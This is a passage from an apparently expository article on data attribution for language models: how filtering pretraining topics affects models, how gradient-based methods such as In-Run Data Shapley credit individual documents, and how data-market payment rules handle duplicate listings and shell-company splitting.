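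Tice and colleagues next gave all the models the same additional training as chat assistants. Afterwards, the model that had read extra harmful examples made fewer harmful choices than the unfiltered model. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct later. O'Brien and colleagues describe similar findings by other researchers, whose models trained without toxic text were sometimes less resistant to certain harmful prompts after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, than on general tendencies.

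The side effects in *Alignment Pretraining* were modest. The average score on seven capability tests was 0.49 without filtering, 0.48 with it, and 0.45 for the model trained on good examples throughout pretraining. Each run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, so the researchers did not repeat runs with different random seeds. Their error bars cover only variation between wordings of the test prompts. The unmeasured variation between training runs probably matters little for the fall from 45% to 9%, but more for the rise from 45% to 51%.

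### Where a topic ends

Every result so far measures the effect of removing the documents that a particular filter caught. That matches the effect of removing an idea only if the filter caught the documents that convey the idea and few others.

In *Deep Ignorance*, the amount of text removed depended heavily on the filter. A keyword filter removed 8.42% of the main corpus. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model on data filtered by a much stricter two-step method, which removed 0.94%. The keyword filter removed every document that the two-step filter did, so about nine in ten of the documents it removed were off topic by the stricter standard. The researchers accepted such errors to miss as little relevant text as possible. In a test set of labelled documents, the keyword filter caught about 98% of those on the topic.

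Whether catching 98% of the documents is enough depends on how redundant the idea is. In the bread example, each document closes 5% of the remaining gap. If 100 documents convey the idea, a filter that catches 98% of them leaves two, and v falls from 0.994 to about 0.098. If 10,000 documents convey it, the same filter leaves 200 and v is still 0.99996, so removing nearly every source of a widely repeated idea can have no visible effect. To bring v below one half, the filter would have to miss no more than 13 of the 10,000, a catch rate of 99.87%.

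*Deep Ignorance* may have succeeded partly because of its choice of topic. A specialised fact may appear in only a few documents, and most of those probably use the technical vocabulary on the list. Common ideas appear in all sorts of documents, in everyday language. A filter that looks for "bread" and "refrigerator" would remove an advertisement for a refrigerator with a bread drawer and miss "never put a loaf in the fridge". The documents it misses will include a disproportionate number of paraphrases. O'Brien and colleagues anticipated this problem for their classifier, so they trained it on both the original scientific papers and versions rewritten as articles, lectures and exams.

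Removing a topic also requires defining it. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing set of test questions as their target, and say they did not try to draw a precise line between acceptable and unacceptable knowledge. They built their filter using papers that the test's creators had collected, including papers the questions were based on. This makes it more likely that removing the filtered documents will lower the test score, but less clear that those documents match what another expert would call the topic. For behaviour, some documents may also fit the category more strongly than others. In fine-tuning experiments, *Concept Influence* found that some examples labelled as misaligned were more misaligned than others and had a larger effect on the resulting model.

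A broader filter catches more of the relevant documents but makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose a developer removes all writing about food and the model no longer has the idea about bread. It may have lost only that advice, or it may have lost so much knowledge of food that it can no longer make sense of the question. Testing the model on related ideas would help distinguish the two. If it can still answer that bread contains flour and that milk belongs in the refrigerator, it has probably lost only the advice.

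### Ideas that no remaining document states

Filtering out every statement of an idea might not remove the idea from a model, because the model could infer it from other text. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that language models can do this. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on documents that each gave the distance between an unnamed city and a known one. The model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris and use this to answer other questions about it, without seeing the documents again or writing out any reasoning.

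One distance places the city somewhere on a circle, and a second usually narrows it to two points. No document identified the city as Paris, so a filter looking for that statement would have found nothing to remove. Deleting any one distance would probably have made little difference, because the others were enough to locate the city.

The researchers obtained similar results with other kinds of evidence. A model trained on the results of individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased. Another, trained only on pairs of inputs and outputs, could define the function that connected them and compute its inverse. They also found that the ability was unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to learn complicated structures. Fine-tuning also concentrates the clues in a small dataset, whereas in pretraining they would be scattered among billions of other sentences. The experiments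 show that a model can still learn an idea after every statement of it has been removed from the training data, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary pretraining.

Later filtering experiments provide some indirect evidence. When O'Brien and colleagues tested their models without listing the possible answers, the models scored no better than guessing, so they evidently did not reconstruct many of the missing facts from the remaining 90% of the corpus. But many of those facts are arbitrary experimental details, which are hard to deduce, and the filter also removed much of the surrounding science. Larger models might reconstruct more of the missing facts.

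The models in *Alignment Pretraining* did apply what they learned to new cases. Good examples written for the scenarios based on articles also reduced harmful choices in the scenarios based on textbooks, from 40% to 6%, although no synthetic documents had been written for those. The two sets of scenarios concern similar risks, so some of the examples may have been close to the new cases. Harmful examples did not change the rate in the textbook scenarios, which stayed at 40%. These results concern a tendency rather than a fact, and the model may have picked up a general pattern instead of reasoning to a conclusion.

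Suppressing knowledge in a finished model is a poor way to test whether the model can infer that knowledge from other facts. Matlin and colleagues note that suppressed behaviour can return after training on facts that do not imply the suppressed ones. When this happens, the model probably still had the knowledge. Retraining without the relevant documents rules out this explanation if the filter caught them all.

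If a model still has an idea after a developer has removed the documents that state it, a sensible next step is to remove the premises as well. For the idea about bread, these would include text on how starch recrystallises and on the temperature of a refrigerator. It is then much harder to decide which documents to remove, because information about refrigerator temperatures appears in manuals, food safety advice and chemistry lessons, and removing it all would affect much else of what the model learns. There may be no group of documents whose removal eliminates this idea and little else.

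### From the group to its members

If removing a topic from the training data eliminates an idea from the model, then the model needed something in the removed documents to learn that idea, given the text that remained. The removed documents might still not have been enough on their own. For example, a model trained only on the hazardous biology papers might not learn enough English to answer the questions.

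We also can't tell from a group's effect how its members combined to produce it. In the bread examples, the joint effect was the same whether any one document was enough or all of them were necessary. Some members may have contributed nothing. If about nine in ten of the documents that O'Brien and colleagues' keyword filter caught were off topic, most of the group probably had little to do with the result, and a document's membership in the group is very weak evidence that it taught the model anything.

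Dividing the effect by the number of documents would not help either. It would give every document the same score, even if some were off topic or pushed the model in the opposite direction from the others.

A developer could learn more by restoring parts of the topic to the filtered corpus and retraining. If restoring one publisher's articles brings the idea back, those articles were sufficient when combined with the remaining text. If restoring only another publisher's articles also brings it back, neither set was necessary. Restoring a single document measures its effect on a model trained on no other document about the topic. That effect may be far larger than the document's leave-one-out influence in the full corpus, as in the bread example with diminishing returns.

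## Crediting documents during a single training run

The comparisons so far involve at least two finished models trained on different data. A developer with only one training run can instead measure how much each document changed the model during training. In-Run Data Shapley, a method from Wang and colleagues, treats the run as a series of small updates, divides the credit for each update among the documents involved, and then adds up each document's credits.

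### One update at a time

At each step of training, the model processes a small batch of documents, and the training algorithm moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch. Write wₜ for the parameters before step t, Bₜ for the batch, and g_z for the gradient of the loss on document z. The learning rate, ηₜ, sets the size of the step. Under the simplest training rule, stochastic gradient descent (SGD),

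wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ Σ g_z,

where the sum runs over the documents in Bₜ.

To study an idea, one chooses a test text y that expresses it. The utility of a subset S of the batch is the amount by which the loss on y would fall if only the documents in S contributed to the update:

uₜ(S) = ℓ(wₜ, y) − ℓ(wₜ − ηₜ Σ g_z, y),

where ℓ is the loss and the sum now runs over S. Wang and colleagues use the opposite sign, but in this version a helpful document gets positive credit.

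A batch of 16 documents has 65,536 subsets, so calculating exact Shapley values at every step would take far too long. Each update changes the model only slightly, however, so a simple approximation to the loss works well. Following its slope in a straight line gives

uₜ(S) ≈ ηₜ Σ g_y · g_z,

where g_y is the gradient of the loss on the test text. Each document adds the same amount to every subset, so its Shapley value is its own term:

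creditₜ(z) ≈ ηₜ g_y · g_z.

This product is positive if the change that helps the model predict z also helps it predict y, and negative if that change makes its predictions of y worse.

The second-order version also takes account of the curvature of the loss on y, given by its Hessian H_y. Each pair of documents in the batch now has a joint term. In a random order, each member of a pair comes second half the time, so the Shapley value splits the joint term equally:

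creditₜ(z) ≈ ηₜ g_y · g_z − ½ηₜ² g_zᵀ H_y Σ gⱼ,

where the sum runs over every document j in Bₜ, including z.

A document's total credit is the sum of its credits over the steps that used it. In tests on GPT-2, the average error in uₜ(S), with outliers trimmed, was generally below 10% for the first-order version and below 4% for the second-order version. To within that error, the credits of all the documents add up to the total fall in the loss on y during the run.

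Wang and colleagues interpret the sum of the utilities for a subset S as the change in loss over the whole run if training had used only S. But each step in the calculation starts from the parameters the full run had reached. If S contains only the last of a hundred documents on bread, the sum measures what that document added to a model already trained on the other 99. A model trained on that document alone could gain much more from it.

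The first-order sum is the same as an idealised form of TracIn, an earlier method of gradient tracing, which adds up these gradient products over the course of training. The practical version of TracIn used only a few saved copies of the model, because calculating a separate gradient for every document at every step was too slow. Wang and colleagues found a faster way. In a simple layer of the network, the gradient for a document is a table formed by multiplying two lists of numbers: a, the layer's inputs, and b, the gradient at its outputs. The product of two such gradients is

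(a₁ · a₂) × (b₁ · b₂),

so one can calculate it without building either table. Ordinary training already produces both lists, and including the test text in the batch provides its lists too. The first-order version hardly slows training, and the second-order version takes about twice as long as training alone.

However, somebody has to choose the test text before training begins. Tracing a claim found in a finished model would require copies of the model saved during training, and the result would only be approximate.

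### Copies in the same batch and in different batches

Wang and colleagues say that if the training set contains many copies of a document, the interaction term reduces the document's credit and spreads the value among the copies. But the sum in their formula runs over the batch Bₜ, not the whole training set, so this happens only among copies in the same batch.

Copies of a text rarely share a batch. In the GPT-2 experiment, the batch size was 16 and the rankings covered about 320,000 texts. If training uses each text once, in random order, the chance that two given copies share a batch is about one in 21,000. A hundred copies make 4,950 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that share a batch is only about 0.23.

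Redundancy between batches instead affects credit by changing the model. Suppose a model has a single parameter that controls the probability p it gives to a claim. The gradient of its loss on the claim is proportional to 1 − p. A training document identical to the claim has the same gradient, so its first-order credit, which is proportional to the product of the two gradients, is proportional to (1 − p)². A copy that the model reads when p is 0.5 therefore gets 25 times as much credit as one it reads when p is 0.9. A copy gets less credit if documents the model has already read have raised p, but copies it reads later have no effect on that credit.

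In the earlier example, two identical training items each move a parameter by 0.1. The loss has a slope of 0.4 and a curvature of 2, so training on both items lowers it by 0.04. If they share a batch, the second-order formula gives each item 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02. If they are in separate batches, the first gets 0.03 and the second 0.01, assuming that each still moves the parameter by 0.1. The total is the same, but the division depends on how the training program arranged the batches. The first-order formula gives too much credit in both cases, with a total of 0.08 if the items share a batch and 0.06 if they do not.

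### Tracing rewritten texts in GPT-2

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on the Pile, a large public collection of text, after removing the copyrighted material. To see whether credit depends on shared wording, they took three training texts: a Wikipedia passage about the band OAG, a CNN passage about Barack Obama's election, and a passage from Princeton University's website about the chemists Haber and Bosch. They had GPT-4 write several variants of each, used each variant as the test text, and ranked the training texts by credit. The table gives the original's average rank out of about 320,000. It also includes rankings by influence function and by BM25, a standard measure of word overlap.

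| Ranking method | Test text contains the original | Paraphrase | Significant paraphrase | Similar topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 20,917.3 |
| Influence function | 1 | 1 | 39.3 | 292 |
| In-Run, first order | 1 | 1 | 32.3 | 145.6 |
| In-Run, second order | 1 | 1 | 32 | 141.6 |

In the last column, both versions of In-Run Data Shapley still rank the original in the top 0.05%, although BM25 finds little overlap in wording. This is some evidence that gradient methods can link texts that share few words. The small models trained on random parts of a corpus did not clearly link such texts.

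The similar topics are sometimes only loosely related to the originals. For example, the passage about OAG led to a story about a classical violinist who tries jazz. GPT-4's prompt also included the original passage as an example, so it could copy the structure. The variant of the CNN passage is about the legalisation of same-sex marriage, but both texts begin on the morning after a historic decision and then quote a headline from *The New York Times*. The gradients may reflect this shared pattern rather than a shared idea.

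BM25 did much better than the gradient methods on the significant paraphrases, which kept most of the names and dates and so were easy to match to the original by word overlap. The gradient measure ranked the original about 32nd on average among the training texts that helped GPT-2 predict the paraphrase. But that average covers only three originals, so it could come from ranks of 1, 1 and 95.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the influence function ranked the originals lower because leave-one-out estimates are noisy. However, they calculated influence only for the model's last linear layers, which may explain part of the gap. The first-order and second-order versions of In-Run Data Shapley differ very little, as one would expect if similar texts seldom shared a batch.

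In another test, about 16% of the training texts had negative second-order credit for predicting a general validation set. Retraining without texts that had negative credit took about 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss. The credits therefore contain useful information about large groups of texts, but this experiment did not test whether any one text's credit was the right size.

### From a rank to a royalty

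Wang and colleagues conclude from the table that some data owners "should receive a certain royalty share" for generated text that does not resemble their work, but a rank alone is not enough to support that conclusion.

Suppose a training text ranks 146th by credit for a story. The 145 texts above it each have at least as much credit, so it can account for at most 1/146 of all the positive credit, or about 0.7%, and possibly almost none. A text that ranks 32nd could have anywhere from almost none to about 3%. Even the text that ranks first may have only a small share if the credit is spread over thousands of others.

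In-Run Data Shapley calculates a credit for each text, so one could report each text's share of the total instead of its rank. The paper includes a distribution of credits in which most texts are close to zero and a few are much higher. This is consistent with a few texts mattering most, but it does not show how much credit the original passages received for each kind of rewriting.

The ranks also don't show whether GPT-2 needed the original to predict the test text. Many of the texts ranked above the original may cover the same subject, and others just below it may have nearly the same credit. If so, GPT-2 might do just as well without the original. Testing this would require retraining the model without the original, and then without the whole group of similar texts.

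The experiment also doesn't match the legal question. GPT-4 wrote the story about the violinist, and the credits measure how GPT-2's training data helped GPT-2 predict it. They are not evidence of which documents GPT-4 drew on, or of which would matter for a story GPT-2 wrote itself.

### Credit by reading order

In the bread example, each of a hundred documents closes 5% of the remaining gap. If they are all copies of one text, and the model trains on them in separate batches, the first copy raises v by 0.05 and the hundredth by about 0.0003. The first therefore gets about 160 times as much credit for the same words. If the order were reversed, these two copies would swap scores.

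| Position of the copy | Credit in this run | Effect of deleting it | Average credit over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.0500 | 0.0003 | 0.0099 |
| 10th | 0.0315 | 0.0003 | 0.0099 |
| 50th | 0.0040 | 0.0003 | 0.0099 |
| 100th | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0099 |

The first fourteen copies receive just over half of the credit, and the last fifty receive about 7%. The averages in the last column are the Shapley values from the original example. In-Run Data Shapley averages over orders only within each batch and keeps the batches in the order of the actual run.

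The credits in this example satisfy the symmetry axiom. The axiom applies to the utility that Wang and colleagues define, under which a copy in batch 1 and a copy in batch 100 contribute differently, so the axiom does not require them to have equal scores.

Wang and colleagues found a similar decline in GPT-2. Over the first 10,000 training steps, the average credit that documents in each domain received for a mathematical test text approached zero. They attribute this to diminishing returns. Credit for general web pages started positive, soon became negative and then moved towards zero, perhaps because the model first learned basic English from them and later learned little that helped with mathematics. These averages cover whole domains, so they do not isolate repeated statements of one idea.

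The learning rate also affects credit, because it multiplies the first-order product. In this training setup it ranged from 0.00006 to 0.0006, so the same two gradients would produce ten times as much first-order credit at the maximum as at the minimum, regardless of what a document contains or what the model already knows. For the same reason, an original in the table of rewritten texts might have ranked higher or lower if the model had read it at a different stage of training.

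### Learning and forgetting a fact

The bread example assumes that a model keeps everything it learns. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tested how knowledge builds up when the same fact appears repeatedly. They used GPT-4 to write passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, so that no model could have seen these facts before. They then added the passages to the data as they continued training OLMo, an open language model whose developers published intermediate versions and the original data order.

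In one condition, the model received the same passage ten times, once every 100 steps. In another, it received a different paraphrase each time, and in a third it received the passage only once. After every step, the researchers measured the log-probability the model gave to the final words of test sentences. Some of these sentences came directly from the passage, some were paraphrases, and some required combining facts from several sentences.

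In the 7-billion-parameter model, log-probability rose soon after each exposure and then fell until the next one. The gains accumulated because the model lost only part of each gain before the next exposure. The rises were largest for sentences copied from the passage and smallest for those that combined facts. The average rise per exposure was highest when the model saw the passage only once, because the first encounter with a fact had the largest effect. This fits the diminishing returns in the bread example.

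Exact repeats produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases, even on the reworded test sentences. But the model usually forgot what it had learned more quickly with repeats than with paraphrases. Chang and colleagues compared forgetting rates for three kinds of test sentence at three stages of pretraining. Forgetting was slower with paraphrases in seven of the nine comparisons, equally fast in one and faster in one. By 2,000 steps, repeats and paraphrases had produced similar overall gains.

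If each document is credited as the model reads it, its credit can include knowledge that the model later forgets. Suppose each of ten passages raises the log-probability of a fact by 0.3, and the model loses 0.2 between one passage and the next. Immediately after the tenth, the net gain is 10 × 0.3 − 9 × 0.2 = 1.2, but the passages have received a total credit of 3.0. For all the credits to add up to the net gain, the documents in between must receive a total of −1.8, even if they have nothing to do with the fact and only happened to change the same parameters.

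Forgetting also changes which document contributes most to the finished model. If an idea appears often, the model may learn most of it from early documents, while later ones mainly maintain it. If the idea appears only twice, far apart, the model may have forgotten most of what it learned from the first document before training reaches the second. Chang and colleagues hypothesize that models learn rare facts poorly because the interval between exposures exceeds a "learnability threshold", beyond which a model cannot accumulate knowledge of a fact. Models may retain real facts better than invented ones, because other documents often contain related information.

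### Following an effect to the end of training

In-Run Data Shapley measures a document's immediate effect on the loss. Another family of methods estimates how much of that effect survives until training ends. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, define the target as follows: leave document z out of the update at step s, continue with the same later batches, and measure the change in the final model's loss on the test text. For SGD, the standard estimate is

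effect ≈ ηₛ g_yᵀ (I − η_T₋₁H_T₋₁) … (I − ηₛ₊₁Hₛ₊₁) g_z,

where T is the number of steps, g_y is the test gradient at the end of training, and g_z is the document's gradient at step s. Each H is the Hessian of the loss on a later batch, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves the effect unchanged. Each bracket therefore calculates how one later update would alter the effect of the omission.

In the bread example, leaving out the first copy initially leaves the model 0.05 behind. But each later copy closes 5% of the remaining gap, so it also reduces this shortfall by 5%. After 99 more copies, the shortfall is 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0003. Leaving out the hundredth copy produces the same shortfall, because no later copy reduces it. A score that includes these later effects is therefore the same for all hundred copies, and equals their leave-one-out influence. The large credit for the first copy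 measures an early gain that the other copies would have supplied anyway.

Deng and colleagues tested how accurately such formulas predict the results of retraining. Existing formulas assume SGD, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, an optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients and scales the change in each parameter separately. They derived a formula for AdamW and compared the predictions of both types of formula with the results of retraining without the omitted data. The table gives the rank correlations.

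| Model and learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, 0.00005 | 0.432 | 0.825 |
| GPT-2, 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 0.000002 | 0.197 | 0.342 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The AdamW formula was better in every case, but at the highest learning rate it still predicted the order for Llama poorly. Deng and colleagues explain that the estimate treats the effect of each later update as linear. Higher learning rates make the error at each step larger, and more errors accumulate when more steps remain. In experiments with small image classifiers, the formula ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly when only a few steps remained.

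Errors accumulate over training steps, so the final effect of an early document is especially hard to estimate. In-Run Data Shapley avoids this accumulation by considering only one step, but Wang and colleagues used its SGD formula as an approximation when they trained GPT-2 with AdamW, a different optimizer. With their settings, a batch's gradient has a weight of only 0.1 in the running average AdamW uses for that step's update. Most of the gradient's effect therefore comes in later steps, but the SGD formula counts it all at once. Chang and colleagues allowed for this delay by looking for the peak in log-probability within 50 steps of each exposure.

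Deng and colleagues did not test In-Run Data Shapley, so their correlations do not directly measure its accuracy. They did use each of the two formulas to choose training data by its expected effect two to ten steps ahead, and the AdamW formula led to better models in all four settings. This suggests that the choice of optimizer matters over short periods too.

### Whether reading order should count

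A training program usually shuffles its documents at random. If two newspapers publish the same column, it seems arbitrary to give one of them 160 times the credit because its copy came first in the shuffle. To measure what the column contributes to training in general, one can average over many possible orders. Interchangeable documents then get equal scores, and the scores do not depend on a particular random seed.

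However, Wang, Song and colleagues object in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* that such averages do not describe the particular run that produced a deployed model. They point out that influence functions assume the order of the data makes no difference, although modern training is sensitive to it. On this view, equal scores would misdescribe a run in which the first copy raised the model's probability for the idea and the last had almost no effect. Matlin and colleagues similarly note that the path of training contains information that the final model does not.

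Both positions are reasonable because they concern different quantities. Averaging credit over document orders does not show when this model learned the idea, and the credits from one run can't be used to predict the effect of deleting a document.

Crediting documents in the order the model read them can also misrepresent how they worked together. Suppose a model acquires an idea only after reading three documents about it, and the first two do not change its predictions. Step-by-step credit goes entirely to the third document, although the first two were just as necessary. If one of the others had come last, it would have received all the credit instead. The record of the run shows when the model's predictions changed, but it does not show that the last document was more responsible than the first two.

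Random shuffling is also only one way to order training data. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, had a final stage with more scientific and instructional text. When a developer deliberately puts some documents last, that placement is part of the training method, and an average over every possible order would include many orders the developer would never use. One could instead keep the stages fixed and average over random orders within each stage.

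## Paying suppliers who hold copies of the same data

When a developer pays for training data in proportion to its credit, suppliers can respond by changing what they submit and how many names they submit it under. A rule that measures credit well may therefore be a bad way to divide money. Redundancy makes this problem worse because suppliers can copy their data for free.

Agarwal and colleagues designed their market with this problem in mind. A buyer brings a prediction task and says how much an improvement in accuracy is worth. For example, a logistics company may want to forecast demand from shops' records of foot traffic. The market trains a model on the sellers' data, charges the buyer based on the improvement, and divides the payment among the sellers. The buyer receives only predictions, so it can't resell the data.

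### Listing the same data twice

If sellers A and B hold identical data worth a payment of 1, leave-one-out pays them nothing and the Shapley value pays each of them 1/2, as with any two interchangeable documents. If A lists her data a second time under another name, the Shapley value gives each of the three identical listings 1/3, so A receives 2/3 and B receives 1/3. The buyer's predictions are no better and the total payment is the same, so A's extra 1/6 comes from B. With 98 copies, A would receive 99% of the money.

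Agarwal and colleagues therefore add a condition that they call robustness to replication. If ψ is a seller's payment before copying and ψ⁺ is the payment to each listing afterwards, the condition is

ψ⁺(A) + Σ ψ⁺(copies of A) ≤ ψ(A) + ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. In other words, copying must not noticeably increase a seller's total. To satisfy this condition, they reduce each listing's Shapley value φ according to its similarity to every other listing:

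payment(i) = φ(i) × exp(−λ Σ sim(i, j)).

The similarity, sim, runs from 0 to 1, and identical data scores 1. The proof sets λ to the natural logarithm of 2, so each additional identical listing halves the payment for a listing. A and B then receive 1/4 each. If A adds a copy, each of the three listings receives 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, so A's total falls to 1/6.

This removes A's reason to copy, but the market no longer pays out all the money it collects. Even when both sellers are honest, they receive only half of it between them. If A adds a copy anyway, B's payment falls from 1/4 to 1/12, although B has done nothing. Agarwal and colleagues see some benefit in the penalty, because it encourages sellers to offer data that differs from what the market already has.

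They also prove that no rule can be robust to replication and always pay out the full amount if the market doesn't know who owns each listing. A short calculation shows why. Let p(n) be the payment to each of n identical listings, and suppose that copying may never increase a seller's total. A seller who owns one of n listings and adds a copy will own two of n + 1, so 2p(n + 1) cannot exceed p(n). If a single listing receives at most 1, it follows that

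p(n) ≤ 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

Three identical listings can therefore receive at most 3/4 between them, and ten can receive at most about 2%.

### Shapley and Banzhaf payments after copying

When any one listing is enough, the Banzhaf value pays the upper limit of 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. No rule that treats listings anonymously and never rewards copying can pay more in this case. The table compares the three rules as A adds copies. Each cell shows A's total, then B's payment.

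| Copies A adds | Shapley | Banzhaf | Shapley with similarity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| 1 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/4 | 1/6, 1/12 |
| 2 | 3/4, 1/4 | 3/8, 1/8 | 3/32, 1/32 |

Under the Banzhaf value, A gains nothing from her first copy and loses from her second. But B's payment halves with each copy, and the total paid falls from 1 to 3/4 and then to 1/2. If A and B are competitors, A could add one copy to hurt B without lowering her own payment. The market could scale the payments up until they sum to 1, but A would then receive 2/3 after one copy and 3/4 after two, just as under the Shapley value.

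*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves more general versions of these results for submodular games, in which a player never adds more to a larger group than to a smaller group contained in it. The paper also assumes that a copy adds nothing to a group that already has the original or another copy. Under these conditions, copying never lowers a player's total Shapley payment. The total rises with each copy towards what the player's data would be worth alone, and the first copy brings the largest gain. The total Banzhaf payment stays the same after one copy, then falls towards zero as more are added.

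In one example, a player adds 3 when it joins first, 2 on average when it joins second and 1 when it joins last. Its Shapley value is the average of these, which is 2. If it makes a copy of itself, the two together receive 7/3, and with more copies the total approaches 3. Extra copies make it more likely that one of them will join early, when diminishing returns make its contribution largest.

Copying can reduce a Shapley payment when returns do not diminish. Suppose that A's data and the data of another supplier, C, have value only when combined. Each supplier receives 1/2 of that value. If A lists a copy, C gets the credit whenever at least one of A's listings joins before it, which happens in two thirds of the orders. A's two listings share the remaining 1/3. Whether a supplier gains from copying therefore depends on how its data combines with everyone else's.

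A seller might also alter its copies slightly to avoid detection. Han and colleagues show that this makes little difference to the payments as long as an altered copy adds almost nothing once another version is present. But their result covers only suppliers who copy their own data. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Faithful Group Shapley Value* that the Banzhaf value doesn't deter someone who only copies other people's data. If B is the sole supplier of an idea and receives 1, a thief who lists a copy will receive 1/2 and leave B with 1/2. Leave-one-out would pay the thief nothing, but it would also reduce B's payment to zero.

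### When a copy improves the model

Agarwal and colleagues assume that copied data does not change a model's accuracy, and say that this holds for essentially all machine learning algorithms. It often doesn't hold for language models, which learn a text better when it is repeated. In the bread example with diminishing returns, each document closes 5% of the remaining gap, whether or not it is a copy.

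When an idea is already more redundant, a larger share of what a supplier gains by adding a copy comes out of other suppliers' payments. If the market has only two documents, one from A and one from B, each has a Shapley value of about 0.049. When A adds a copy, her total rises to 0.095 and B's payment falls only slightly, so nearly all of A's gain reflects an improvement in the model. If the market already has a hundred documents, a copy still almost doubles its owner's payment, from 0.0099 to 0.0197, but the model improves by only 0.0003, and about 97% of the owner's gain comes from the other suppliers.

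Even when a copy improves the model, the developer has little reason to pay for it, because the developer could get the same improvement by training twice on the document it already has.

A market can instead charge suppliers for taking part. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek, 2019) describes a market in which every participant both supplies data and buys a model. Each participant pays a fee in advance, and the market refunds the part for any improvement it fails to deliver. Anyone who opens a second account for copied data must pay a second fee, which is meant to cancel out the extra income.

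In such a market, two hospitals with identical data would neither pay nor receive anything, because pooling their data would improve neither hospital's model. Ohrimenko and colleagues assume increasing returns, the opposite of redundancy, in their proof, though they say the market can be robust without this assumption. The design also suits hospitals better than people who write about bread, because most of those writers do not want to buy a model.

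### Shell companies

A supplier can also increase its income without copying anything. Data markets often treat each supplier's whole dataset as one player, because suppliers sell data in batches and there are far fewer suppliers than documents. Lee and colleagues found that a supplier can then gain by dividing its dataset among several companies it secretly owns, which they call a shell company attack.

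Suppose that A and B each own 50 of the hundred bread documents, and that returns diminish as before. The Shapley value then gives each supplier 0.497, half of the total of 0.994. If B divides the same documents equally between two companies, A receives 0.417 and B's companies receive 0.577 in total. If B instead sets up 50 companies with one document each, A receives 0.336 and B's companies receive 0.659 in total.

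Splitting into many companies works for much the same reason as copying. When B's documents form one block, B either joins before A and gets credit for the large early improvements, or joins after A and gets little. Once B has many companies, some usually join before A and get that credit. Lee and colleagues prove that splitting raises a supplier's expected payment if all the data comes from the same distribution and returns diminish at a slowing rate, as they do in this example.

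To prevent the attack, the Faithful Group Shapley Value calculates the Shapley value of every document separately and pays each group the sum of its members' values. It is the only rule that satisfies both the four axioms that define the Shapley value and a fifth, faithfulness, when two of the original four, null player and symmetry, are restated to take account of a group's individual members. Faithfulness requires that a group's payment stay the same however the other suppliers divide up their data.

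This follows from the case where everyone outside a group sells each document separately. By faithfulness, each of those documents earns what it would if the group's documents were also sold separately, which is its individual Shapley value. The payments must add up to the total, so the group receives the sum of its own documents' Shapley values. In the example, A and B each receive 0.497, no matter how many companies B creates.

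Lee and colleagues tested the attack on royalties for generated images. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on 30 logos from each of four brands, then measured how much each brand's logos raised the likelihood of images generated for a given brand. They then repeated the experiment with the Google and Sprite logos each split into groups of 20 and 10. Under the ordinary group Shapley value, splitting the logos substantially increased both brands' shares, and for images of a Vodafone logo, each received a larger share than Vodafone. The faithful shares barely changed.

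Apart from estimation error, the faithful shares could not have changed, because they are sums over the same images. The experiment mainly shows that the attack can have a large effect in a real image generator. Another experiment shows that grouping affects results even when nobody is cheating. It used data on 442 people with diabetes to measure how much different groups contributed to a model that predicts the progress of the disease. The ordinary group Shapley value ranked the young, the middle-aged or the old as the most valuable age group, depending on how people were divided. The faithful version always ranked the young highest.

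Paying for each document separately rewards suppliers who have more documents. If A copies all 50 of her documents, she owns two thirds of the listings and receives two thirds of the money. She would receive the same share if she split each article into two pages and each page had the same effect as a whole article. Faithfulness prevents suppliers from gaining by regrouping a fixed set of documents, but they can still gain by changing the set. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates first, and say that preventing both copying and shell companies in general remains an open problem.

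### An impossibility theorem

Burnat and Davidson (2026) prove in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* that if a payment rule pays every account exactly its Shapley value in the game whose players are the accounts suppliers report, a supplier can sometimes increase its total payment by replacing one account with several.

One example is enough to prove this. Suppose A and B hold different data and the model learns nothing unless it has both. Each supplier has a Shapley value of 1/2. A then splits her data between two accounts so that the model learns nothing without both of them and B's. For instance, A might cut an explanation of why bread goes stale into two halves that make sense only together, while B supplies the temperature of a refrigerator. Each of the three accounts now has a Shapley value of 1/3, so A receives 2/3.

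These payments are the same as when A copies data that B also has, even though any one listing was enough in that case and all three are necessary here. As in the bread examples, this difference does not affect the Shapley value.

The first property in the impossibility theorem already fixes every payment, so the theorem shows only that suppliers can sometimes exploit the Shapley value by splitting their data. It does not rule out other rules. In the same example, the Banzhaf value pays A 1/2 whether she has one account or two, and 3/8 if she has three. Agarwal and colleagues' earlier result is broader in one respect, because it covers every anonymous rule that pays out the full amount.

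### Merging accounts

Burnat and Davidson avoid the conflict by giving up the first property. Their market merges pieces of data into a cluster when there is evidence that they are the same, such as very similar content or a shared licence record. It replaces the contents of each cluster with a standard version, so extra copies have no effect on the model used to calculate payments. It then calculates Shapley or Banzhaf values for the clusters instead of the accounts, and divides each cluster's payment among the accounts that supplied it.

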